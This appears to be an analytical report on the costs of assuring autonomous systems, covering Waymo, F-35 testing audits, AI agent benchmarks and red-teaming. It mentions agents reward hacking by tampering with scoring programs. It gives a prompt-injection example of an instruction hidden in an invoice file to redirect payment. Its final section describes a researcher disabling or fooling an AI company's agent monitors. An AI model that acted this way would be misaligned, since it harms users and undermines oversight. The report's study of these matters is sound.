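A larger fleet spreads its fixed costs over more miles. If validating a year's software costs $100 million, that adds 48 cents a mile over the 208 million miles that Waymo drives in a year at 4 million a week. The same work would cost about $14 a mile for a fleet of 100 cars, each driving as much as a Waymo taxi. At the assumed wages, removing safety drivers would save the larger fleet about $530 million a year, easily covering the extra $100 million. The smaller fleet would save only $18 million, which is less than the validation would cost.

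Total spending is consistent with such savings. Other Bets' operating costs rose by about 36% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's miles in California nearly doubled over the same period. If its mileage grew as fast elsewhere, cost per mile fell by roughly 30%. That figure covers all costs, however, and assurance costs might have moved differently.

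Remote assistance has not produced a similar saving recently. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen over time, but Hubbard's figures from the California regulator show 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The cost per ride can even rise, because cars also need help when empty. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1%.

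New roads and cities add costs back. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides dipped during the pause. They averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from a peak of 330,400 in April. In August the regulator let Waymo expand its service to 18 counties. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% that quarter, and Hubbard suggests that preparing new territory may be one reason. If so, some of the cost of entering a city is counted with ordinary empty miles.

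How much evidence is needed in a new city depends on how well evidence from other cities applies there. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's record in one of these cities is therefore a fairly good guide to the next, though perhaps not to a snowy one. If a regulator in a city like Atlanta ignored the other cities and wanted local proof that Waymo has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, the company would need to drive nearly 14 million miles there without one, which would take a fleet of 200 cars about a year. Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without such a crash, which is too few for that proof.

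Waymo pools its miles across software versions because dividing them would leave too few crashes to compare. A problem in the latest version could therefore stay hidden behind years of good results from earlier ones. Checking one version for serious crashes requires 14 million miles, which Waymo could drive in about four weeks at 4 million miles a week. A 100-car fleet would have to run the same software for two years to cover that distance.

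## Audits and cost studies of defence programmes

Weapons programmes spend public money, so their accounts are more open than those of Alphabet, which doesn't publish what it spends on showing that Waymo's cars are safe. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the largest weapons programmes for Congress. It compares spending and schedules with the original plan and asks officials and contractors what went wrong.

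A programme's overrun doesn't show how much its assurance costs grew. Suppose an army budgets $100 million for a drone, including $30 million for testing, and spends $150 million, including $35 million for testing. Only $5 million of the $50 million overrun is for testing. Another programme might stay within its budget by cancelling half its tests, which would lower its assurance cost but leave less reason to be confident in the drone.

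Restrictions on publication also limit what outsiders can learn. The South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20 years* (2026) reports that the Pentagon stopped GAO from publishing its June 2026 audit of the F-35 fighter because officials had decided it contained Controlled Unclassified Information. Congress's four defence committees received the audit, but the public can see only its title. Allison (2026), in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, explains that the label restricts who may handle a document and is not a secrecy classification. Even so, Britain's defence ministry had not seen the audit by September, although Britain flies the F-35.

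The latest public accounts are therefore slightly older. They are GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) and *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

### The F-35 upgrade

The Pentagon is upgrading the single-pilot F-35 through two linked projects. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) replaces the main computers, the memory and the cockpit displays. Block 4 relies on that equipment to add weapons, radar improvements and other capabilities.

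| | Original plan | Latest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Block 4 cost | $10.6 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Block 4 completion | 2026, with 66 capabilities | 2031 at the earliest, with fewer capabilities |
| TR-3 cost | $712 million | $1.9 billion |
| First combat-capable aircraft with TR-3 | 2023 | 2026 |

The original TR-3 price comes from The Edge Singapore, and the other figures come from GAO. The Block 4 estimate dates from 2021, before officials cut the project back, so nobody outside the programme knows what the smaller version will cost. GAO attributes the increase to a wider scope, development delays, upgrades to tests and laboratories, and the lack of a sound business case. Of these, only the test and laboratory upgrades look like assurance costs, and GAO doesn't give a separate figure for them.

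TR-3 ran late for several reasons. The design of its main processor was immature, so the supplier delivered too few processors, late and with defects. A new set of sensors to detect threats such as missiles was still in testing. The software didn't start up reliably and had problems with the radar and cockpit displays. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days. TR-3 was the main cause, but other parts were also scarce. In February 2025 the last stage of the production line had more than 4,000 parts shortages, twice the historic average, and fewer than half involved TR-3 hardware.

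Hardly any of this involved giving the aircraft more authority. DOT&E describes the TR-3 software as a "rehost" of the existing software, meant to do the same jobs on new computers. Block 4 includes collision-avoidance technology that might briefly take over from the pilot, but GAO doesn't list it among the causes of delay. TR-3 cost 2.7 times its original price with the pilot's role almost unchanged. An analyst might easily have blamed autonomy for a similar overrun in a drone's software.

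GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes waste in weapons programmes as a systemic loss of billions of dollars that goes beyond overpriced parts. To measure how autonomy affects defence costs, analysts have to subtract this ordinary waste first.

### Late software and slow testing

A programme can fall behind during testing because the tests take too long or because the software isn't fit to test. DOT&E's records for the F-35's older computers, which most of the fleet still uses, point mainly to unfit software.

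| Software version | Test builds planned | Test builds needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not released by September 2025 | No |

The programme planned ten builds for these three versions but needed at least 28. Each new build needs some repeat testing. In the cost formula F + n × v + m × r, the number of changes, m, was nearly three times the planned number.

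In February 2024, when version 30R08 was 11 months late, the test team stopped work on it because of critical faults and unstable software. The team resumed limited testing in October 2024 and began full mission tests only in September 2025, two and a half years after the planned release. Most of that delay probably came from the software, since the full tests had not yet begun.

Too little testing may have made the delay worse. In fiscal year 2025 the team wrote 17 reports of deficiencies in 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E takes this as a sign of inadequate regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change). If so, spending more on assurance early might have made the upgrade cheaper overall.

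Some delays came from a shortage of test resources. Most test missions need eight fully equipped aircraft, so the testers have to plan for 12 because some will be out of service. Funding and contracting delays left them with too few. They also use a simulator for missions that are hard to fly, but DOT&E did not expect the simulator's model of 30R08 to be formally approved until fiscal year 2027. The programme scheduled nine cybersecurity tests for fiscal year 2025 and carried out three, mainly because the test team had lost many of its staff. Cancelling a test reduces spending that year, but the programme still needs the evidence.

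The programme also loses evidence that it could collect cheaply. Pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, but the maintenance database can't record these resets automatically and pilots tend not to report them. The official reliability figures therefore understate how often the software fails.

By May 2025, the military had accepted 174 F-35s that weren't ready for combat, withholding about $5 million on each, or roughly $870 million in all. According to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*, the share of Air Force F-35s able to perform all their missions fell from 36.2% in fiscal year 2024 to 28.5% in 2025. Air Force officials attributed part of the fall to new aircraft with unfinished software. No test budget includes the loss of usable aircraft that resulted from weak assurance.

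### Why choices are harder to test than functions

Military software can be expensive even when a pilot makes the decisions, as in the F-35. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, argue that autonomy adds further work.

Tate and Sparrow (2018) compare autonomous systems with bridges in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*. Engineers can calculate what load a bridge will carry before anyone builds it, and afterwards they only need to confirm that the builders followed the design. No comparable theory predicts how well a given algorithm, trained on given data, will perform a military mission. Developers have to build, test and revise, and they are still doing so at a stage of the programme when the Pentagon expects predictable costs because the technology should be mature.

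Testers also have to choose which situations to try. A tyre can meet far too many combinations of road, weather and temperature to test them all, but engineers know which factors matter and how each affects grip, so they can test a few well-chosen combinations and infer the rest. This works only if the important factors are few and known, and if performance changes smoothly between the tested points or engineers know where it will change abruptly. Tate and Sparrow expect autonomous systems to fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

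A system that reacts to one sensor with ten possible readings needs ten tests to cover them all. With 12 such sensors, there are a trillion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) add that random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each situation will arise in service. The rule of three is therefore unreliable here too, since it assumes that test runs resemble real use.

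Testers also need to learn why a system failed, because a system that misidentifies a threat needs a different repair from one that identifies the threat but judges it unimportant. Tate and Sparrow argue that this takes instruments that record the software's internal steps as well as its final action. Someone has to design those instruments, and the vendor may object that they expose trade secrets.

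The IDA researchers' third argument is that an autonomous system has to be tested for things it must never do. An army doesn't test a rifle to prove that it will never shoot a civilian, because it relies on the selection and training of soldiers to prevent that. If a weapon chooses its own targets, the army needs evidence about the weapon instead. Defence managers usually concentrate on known risks with a chance of around 5%. Ruling out a catastrophe that happens once in 100,000 uses takes about 5,000 times as many trials without a failure as ruling out a 5% risk.

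Not all of these arguments are about autonomy itself. Sparrow and colleagues point out that anti-lock brakes pose no new testing problem. The brakes act without the driver's approval, so they have full authority over one decision, but they make it by comparing a simple sensor reading with a threshold. In the first argument, testing is hard because of the number of possible situations, which is a form of complexity. Software that only pointed out targets to a soldier would face just as many. Haugh and colleagues include checking training data among ten test challenges that autonomy creates or worsens, but an advisory program that learns from data needs the same checks.

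The argument about civilians depends more directly on authority, because it applies when no soldier remains to hold fire. So does the related worry that if every drone in a force runs the same software, they could all make the same mistake at once. An advisory program could give every soldier the same bad advice, but some soldiers might ignore it.

More autonomy might make some testing easier. Sparrow and colleagues expect the number of situations to test to grow even faster when a person and a machine share the work of perceiving and deciding. Testers must then account for what the person notices, how far they trust the machine and when they step in. They also need to involve real operators early and often. A weapon that shares decisions with its operator could therefore cost more to test than one that decides alone, in which case the cost wouldn't rise steadily with autonomy.

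### Estimating a cost without records

Budget planners need a figure before anyone has done the testing. Valerdi and Ryan (2016), in *Costing for the Future*, proposed to get one for unmanned systems by adding up the results of five existing models:

cost = hardware + software + systems engineering + estimate from weight + estimate from performance.

The software term comes from COCOMO II. Some parts of a vehicle could fall under several terms, so the planner has to assign each part to one model to avoid counting it twice. Valerdi and Ryan acknowledge that the data behind traditional hardware and software models didn't come from unmanned autonomous systems. They also couldn't check their method against real projects, because companies keep their costs private and the available accounts use different categories. They expected a typical unit to cost between $1 million and $100 million, based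 on only two machines, a $92.87 million surveillance drone and a $700,000 scouting boat that falls below the range.

None of the five terms measures autonomy. In slides that accompany the paper, however, Valerdi and Ryan suggest adding a measure of autonomy to the systems engineering model, a count of how often a person must interact with the machine during a mission.

| Human interactions per mission | Rating | Assumed effort to integrate the system |
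|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | Very low | Lowest |
| 5–10 | Low | ↓ |
| 3–4 | Nominal | ↓ |
| 1–2 | High | ↓ |
| 0 | Very high | Highest |

The number of interactions is closer to a usable measure of autonomy than a level number, because interactions are a real unit. But the slides assume that effort rises as interactions fall, and they give no multipliers for the increase. The assumption also conflicts with the IDA researchers' view that close teamwork between people and machines is especially hard to test. The count also doesn't capture how much each interaction matters, since a single one could approve one shot or a whole day's attacks.

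The slides also propose a separate factor for whether proven test methods exist. This is sensible, since novelty alone can raise costs, as it did for IDx-DR.

Valerdi and Ryan also examined how four Army systems split their budgets between research, purchase and operation. Research and development, which includes testing, took between 5% and 37%, compared with an industry norm of 10%, and they recommended planning for 15%. These shares are a poor guide to the effect of autonomy, since three of the four projects added equipment to vehicles that the Army already had. For example, if a project spends $20 million on research and reusing vehicles cuts its other costs from $180 million to $80 million, research rises from 10% to 20% of the total even though spending on it hasn't changed.

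Past test budgets may also be much lower than the cost of adequate testing. According to Valerdi and Ryan, many organisations spend most of the money on development and use whatever remains for testing. A model built on such records would predict how much money tends to be left over.

### One drone and a claim about most programmes

Williams and Lawson (2020), in *Analyzing the Challenges and Obstacles to Developing and Fielding Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, their thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, write that autonomous systems need rigorous testing that leads to cost overruns and missed schedules "for most programs".

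Williams and Lawson's thesis examines four military projects: a large drone called Gray Eagle, a kit that lets army trucks drive themselves, a swarm of small drones, and a robot that finds buried explosives. Its argument about cost relies on Gray Eagle, which takes off and lands by itself while an operator on the ground controls most other functions. Annual spending on the drone's research, development and testing peaked between 2010 and 2012, while the Army was preparing and running its operational test and the manufacturer was testing the automatic take-off and landing system. Williams and Lawson conclude that verifying this system drove the cost.

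They acknowledge that their information can't establish a direct relationship between the budget and the operational test, that other major factors probably contributed, and that they are "assuming" the connection. The claim about most programmes is therefore an assertion supported by one suggestive example.

The example is weak for other reasons too. A peak in spending is an overrun only if it exceeds the plan. The Army was also making other changes to the programme around that time, including an increase from 12 Gray Eagle companies to 17. And landing the drone by remote control would also have required testing and training. The effect of autonomy is the difference in cost between automatic and remote-controlled landing, and the thesis has no figure for remote-controlled landing.

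The manufacturer reported 20,000 successful automatic take-offs and landings on runways around the world. If no attempts failed, that record would support an estimated failure rate below about one in 6,700. To the extent that these flights were ordinary missions, the evidence cost the Army little extra.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) compiles recommended methods for testing autonomous systems and is explicitly "not a directive". The binding requirements for weapons come from Directive 3000.09, which the guidebook summarises.

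The directive classifies weapons by their decision authority. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The Pentagon's head of policy, its head of research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before the weapon enters service, the head of policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the head of acquisition.

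Developers must verify the hardware and software, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions and look for unexpected behaviour. These duties continue after the first operational tests. Whenever the software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work. Any new operating state, or mode in which the weapon can run, needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing.

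Much of the cost of following the directive therefore comes from repeating assurance work, and depends on how often the weapon changes. The testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, so they still apply if an operator chooses every target. The extra cost of full autonomy comes from any further requirements reviewers set before approving a weapon that selects its own targets, and the directive sets no standard amount of evidence for that approval.

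The guidebook recommends involving testers when a programme first writes its requirements, and designing the system so that they can test it. This could move assurance spending from the test budget to the design budget. An auditor who compared only test budgets might then conclude that autonomy costs less to assure than it does. The guidebook also excludes decision aids that take no physical action, so it would cover target-recognition software in a drone that acts autonomously on its output, but not the same software when it only advises a pilot.

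### Uncrewed aircraft with separate software contracts

The U.S. Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft could provide better figures. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) describes them as uncrewed jets that would fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. The Air Force expects them to cost less than its current fighters. In February 2026 it began a new phase of developmental testing, which includes fitting weapons to the aircraft.

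On June 17, 2026, the U.S. Air Force awarded contracts to develop and produce the first generation of its autonomous aircraft. General Atomics and Anduril are building the aircraft, and six companies are competing to supply the software that flies the missions. GovConWire reports that the Air Force broke with its usual practice by buying the software separately. On the F-35, faults in the processor, the sensors and the software all contributed to the same overrun. Separate contracts should make it easier to see what the software alone costs.

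Audits and cost studies of defence programmes don't necessarily show what autonomy costs. If the Air Force tried two companies' software in the same aircraft, it would learn which was cheaper to approve, but both might have the same authority. To isolate the cost of autonomy, it would have to keep the aircraft and software the same and approve them first for attacks that a pilot authorises one by one, then for attacks on targets that the aircraft selects. The difference in approval costs would be the cost of the added authority. None of the defence figures above comes from such a comparison.

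## Measured costs of evaluating AI agents

Tests of AI agents leave a much clearer record of their cost than weapons programmes do. Providers charge for the tokens, or fragments of text, that an agent reads and writes, so a tester can price a single attempt at a single task. A failed test attempt normally harms nobody, so criticality can't explain why one test costs more than another. But most of these tests measure what agents can do, and showing that an agent is reliable takes more evidence.

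### How testers evaluate an agent

Testers start with tasks whose results they can check, such as repairing a program. The agent gets instructions, a computer and tools for running commands. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on tokens or time. A scoring program then marks the result. Testers repeat each task because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

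METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, runs each task six times when it evaluates an AI model. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small practice set, choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. They then launch about 1,000 runs. These could finish in a day, but equipment breaks and tasks need repair, so an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Part of that time goes to checking for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit without doing the task, for example by tampering with the scoring program. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. In June 2026 METR couldn't produce a robust result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* presents this as a case of cheating.

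The rules for submitting answers also affect the score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 398 tasks at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five times without, for a total of 23,880 runs. In both cases, the agent could submit up to 999 answers. On a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without it. An agent at work usually has nobody to tell it when its answer is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting a task as solved if any submitted answer is correct therefore overstates how often a user could rely on the agent's work.

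### The bill for one leaderboard

The Hugging Face article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), from the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of evaluation data, collects the costs of AI evaluations. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. The average was $1.84 per run, but costs vary enormously with the kind of work. The per-item costs below are each evaluation's cost divided by its number of items.

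| Benchmark | Work in one evaluation | Cost of one evaluation | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 | $0.02–$5.37 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing results from 45 papers | $2–$510 | $0.04–$11 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Resolving 50 software issues | $4–$1,600 | $0.08–$32 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | $73 |
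| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers from scratch | About $9,500 | $475 |

The wide ranges come from the choice of model, scaffold and token limit. In one comparison, costs differed 33-fold between agent set-ups on identical tasks. Higher spending doesn't reliably buy better results. On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. An inefficient scaffold can therefore raise the cost of a test far more than slightly longer tasks would.

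Grading an AI agent's work can cost more than producing it. An attempt at one PaperBench paper uses about $400 of tokens. Grading that attempt costs $66 with a small model and would cost about $830 with a stronger one, roughly twice as much as the attempt.

The $40,000 covered one run of each task. Running each task eight times would cost roughly $320,000, or about $36,000 for each of the nine models. A company that changed its agent's model every quarter and repeated this eight-run evaluation each time would spend about $142,000 a year.

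Repeated runs are useful because a single run can't show whether an agent is consistent. On a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, an agent succeeded on 60% of single runs but passed all eight runs on only 25% of tasks. If it had an independent 60% chance of success on every run of every task, it would have passed all eight on only 1.7% of tasks. The agent must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others. METR saw the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

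The rule of three requires about 300 runs without a failure to show 99% success, and those runs should therefore cover many different tasks. Someone has to write each new task, work out what counts as success and check that the scoring program can't be fooled. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks.

### Smaller test sets

Testers can shorten a conventional benchmark, in which a model answers fixed questions, without losing much information. Many questions separate strong models from weak ones in the same way, so a few well-chosen ones can replace the rest. One project cut a general-knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. On HELM, a large 2022 collection of such tests, researchers cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order.

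The best comparable method for agents cuts costs by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. It keeps the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed and drops those that nearly all agents passed or failed, but each remaining task still requires a long run whose outcome is partly random. The method would reduce the $320,000 evaluation to between $91,000 and $160,000, whereas savings of 100 to 200 times would have reduced it to a few thousand dollars. Hugging Face reports no general way to shorten benchmarks in which the agent trains a new model.

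Even this saving mostly helps people who want to rank agents. A company that wants to know how often its agent fails can't simply drop the easy tasks, because the agent may spend most of its time on them. And even if a set of 100 questions ranked models perfectly, an agent that answered them all correctly would only have shown that its failure rate is below about 3%.

### How token use grows with task length

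AISI has measured how much more computing longer tasks need. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. For each task they found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it and compared this with the time a skilled person would take. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens = c × (human time)^b,

where c is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the length of a task then increases token use by between 62% and 100%. If human task time stood in for autonomy, this b would be the exponent defined at the start of the report, and the cost of a run would grow no faster than autonomy.

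AISI's own illustration suggests a much steeper rise. It gives thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. Token use grows about 1,000-fold from a minute to an hour, while time grows 60-fold, so the exponent b is ln(1,000)/ln(60), or 1.7. Even if the one-minute task took 10,000 tokens and the one-hour task only a million, b would be 1.1. If b were 1, an agent that used 5,000 tokens on a one-minute task would need 12 million for a 40-hour week, far short of billions. AISI lists the full paper on this relationship as forthcoming and doesn't explain the mismatch.

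The illustration may describe typical runs, whereas the power law describes the cheapest successful ones. The power law also leaves out tasks that no agent solved. If some long tasks went unsolved because agents ran out of tokens, the true slope is steeper than the fitted one.

Another AISI result suggests that b is above 1 when agents have to succeed consistently. AISI estimated the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks on which the best agents succeed 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about two hours to 14. The limit grew 20-fold and the length sevenfold, so b is about 1.5. But this estimate uses the token limit rather than actual use, and many runs end well before reaching the limit. In earlier tests with a 50-million-token limit, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs cost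 about $10 on average and always less than $60.

Task length is also an unreliable guide to the cost of any single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares agents' token use on 500 software tasks with experts' estimates of how long each would take a person. The rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A test budget based on task length should therefore cover many tasks, so that these differences average out.

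The right token limit for each run depends on the purpose of the test. A company that will stop its agent after two million tokens can test it with the same limit. An evaluator looking for dangerous hacking ability has to consider how much an attacker might spend. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a cheaper test would have missed those abilities.

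### Task length and authority

Task length is only a proxy for delegated authority. An agent that asks for approval at every step has little autonomy, even on an eight-hour task. Payment software that nobody checks has a lot, even if each payment is quick. METR warns that its measure of task length describes a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can act by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

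Task length is a somewhat better proxy for autonomy within these benchmarks, because agents normally work through each task without human approval, so a longer task means more work between human checks. But longer tasks also tend to be more complex, with more interdependent parts. An agent that stopped for approval every ten minutes might use nearly as many tokens on an eight-hour task as one that ran without stopping. AISI's exponent therefore measures how the cost of a run grows with the amount of work, and some or all of that growth would remain if a person approved every step.

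### Paying people to set the standard

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the agent succeeds with a stated probability. To find it, METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the data. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5.

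METR estimates t, the time a person takes to complete a task, by paying people to do the tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR typically collects about four attempts per task and averages the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version they studied, too few people succeeded or the times were otherwise unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

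These human attempts become expensive as tasks get longer. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays at least $50 an hour. Four attempts would cost at least $32,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to leave their jobs for several weeks.

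The shortage of long tasks has already made the results imprecise. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

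Errors in the human task times add to the uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible systematic errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10%, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the trend. The stable trend is little help to a company deciding whether to trust an agent with a full day's work, because that decision depends on the horizon itself.

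On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tests public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The longest tasks in METR's old set took people about 30 hours, and the new set includes some that METR estimates would take far longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If METR paid people to attempt tasks of that length, the price of each attempt would grow about tenfold a year.

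Some of the new tasks also need human graders. In one, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. Because an expert has to read each proposed evaluation, rather than a program scoring it automatically, the cost per run no longer depends mainly on tokens.

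### Longer tasks with a stricter standard

Suppose a company tests an agent on tasks that take a person an hour, and each run uses a million tokens. To show 90% success, it needs about 30 runs without a failure, or 30 million tokens. To show 99% success on eight-hour tasks, it needs about 300 such runs. By AISI's power law, each of these runs takes between 8^0.7 and 8 times as many tokens, or 4.3 to 8 million. The total is 1.3 to 2.4 billion tokens, about 43 to 80 times as many as before. If the exponent b is 1.7, as AISI's illustration implies, the increase is about 340-fold.

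The longer tasks account for a factor of between 4.3 and 8 in this increase in token use. The stricter standard accounts for the other factor of ten, and would add it to one-hour tasks too. An analyst who compared only total token use and task lengths would calculate a b of between 1.8 and 2.1. They might conclude that assurance costs grow much faster than autonomy, when the company had become less tolerant of failure.

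The agent must also be good enough to pass. An agent working on tasks at its 50% time horizon would succeed on 29 runs in a row only about once in 537 million attempts. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, then on METR's curve its 99% horizon is about one two-hundredth of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could then do 12-minute tasks with 99% reliability.

That estimate is very rough because it extends the curve far beyond the success rates METR reports. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, since measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a small change in reliability there could shift the horizon a lot.

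Falling token prices could soon offset the increase in token use for abilities that models already have. Cottier, in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At the slower rate, falling prices would offset a 43- to 80-fold increase in token use in about two years, and at the faster rate in under eight months. But longer tasks often need the newest models, and METR cites research showing that spending at the frontier keeps rising even as older abilities get cheaper. The wages of the people who write tasks, attempt them and review suspicious runs aren't falling nearly as fast as token prices.

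### Agents' running costs compared with human wages

If AI agents become more expensive than people on long tasks, the test runs will too. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used a METR chart that shows how each model's 50% time horizon grows as testers raise the spending limit per task. He divided the spending limit by the horizon to get an hourly cost and compared it with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

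For GPT-5, Ord found a cost of about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. In the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR seemed to have estimated the costs of GPT-5 and o3 from the prices of an older model.

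Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why spending per task might rise. Agents may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be using more compute per dollar of human work they replace. Only the second would make agents less competitive with people.

A published reply to Ord argues that agents are mostly just doing larger jobs. It estimates that, for current leading models, successful runs near each model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Ord's figures are much higher because he used spending limits instead of actual costs. A high limit lets an agent finish some four-hour tasks, which raises its estimated 50% horizon a little. Ord's method then divides a limit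 large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours.

The reply is more convincing about what agents cost in use, since companies pay for the tokens their agents consume rather than for the limit. Its main weakness is that it looks mostly at successful runs, and agents may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Counting failed runs raised the median cost for some models, including o3. Testers also pay for failed runs, so when an agent fails often, their cost per completed task is higher than 3% of the human cost.

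The disagreement greatly changes the estimated price of the company's test. Its 300 clean runs of eight-hour tasks represent 2,400 hours of human work. At 3% of $120 an hour, the tokens would cost about $8,600. At Ord's figure of $120 an hour for GPT-5's longer tasks, they would cost $288,000. If the company also had to pay people $50 an hour to do each task once and establish the right result, that would add $120,000, about 14 times the lower estimate for tokens.

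## Red-teaming budgets and what they leave out

Benchmarks measure how often an agent completes tasks written in advance. Red-teamers try to make the agent misbehave, and they change their approach after each attempt. To benchmark an agent that pays invoices, a company might run it on 300 of them and count the mistakes. A red team would forge an invoice. If the agent rejected it, the team might copy a real supplier's letterhead, or hide an instruction in the file to pay a different bank account.

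Red-teamers can also attack the safeguards around an agent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that watches the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, exposing a weakness that no benchmark of the agents themselves would have found. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. METR concluded that current models would find the same attacks very hard, because they plan in text that monitors can read.

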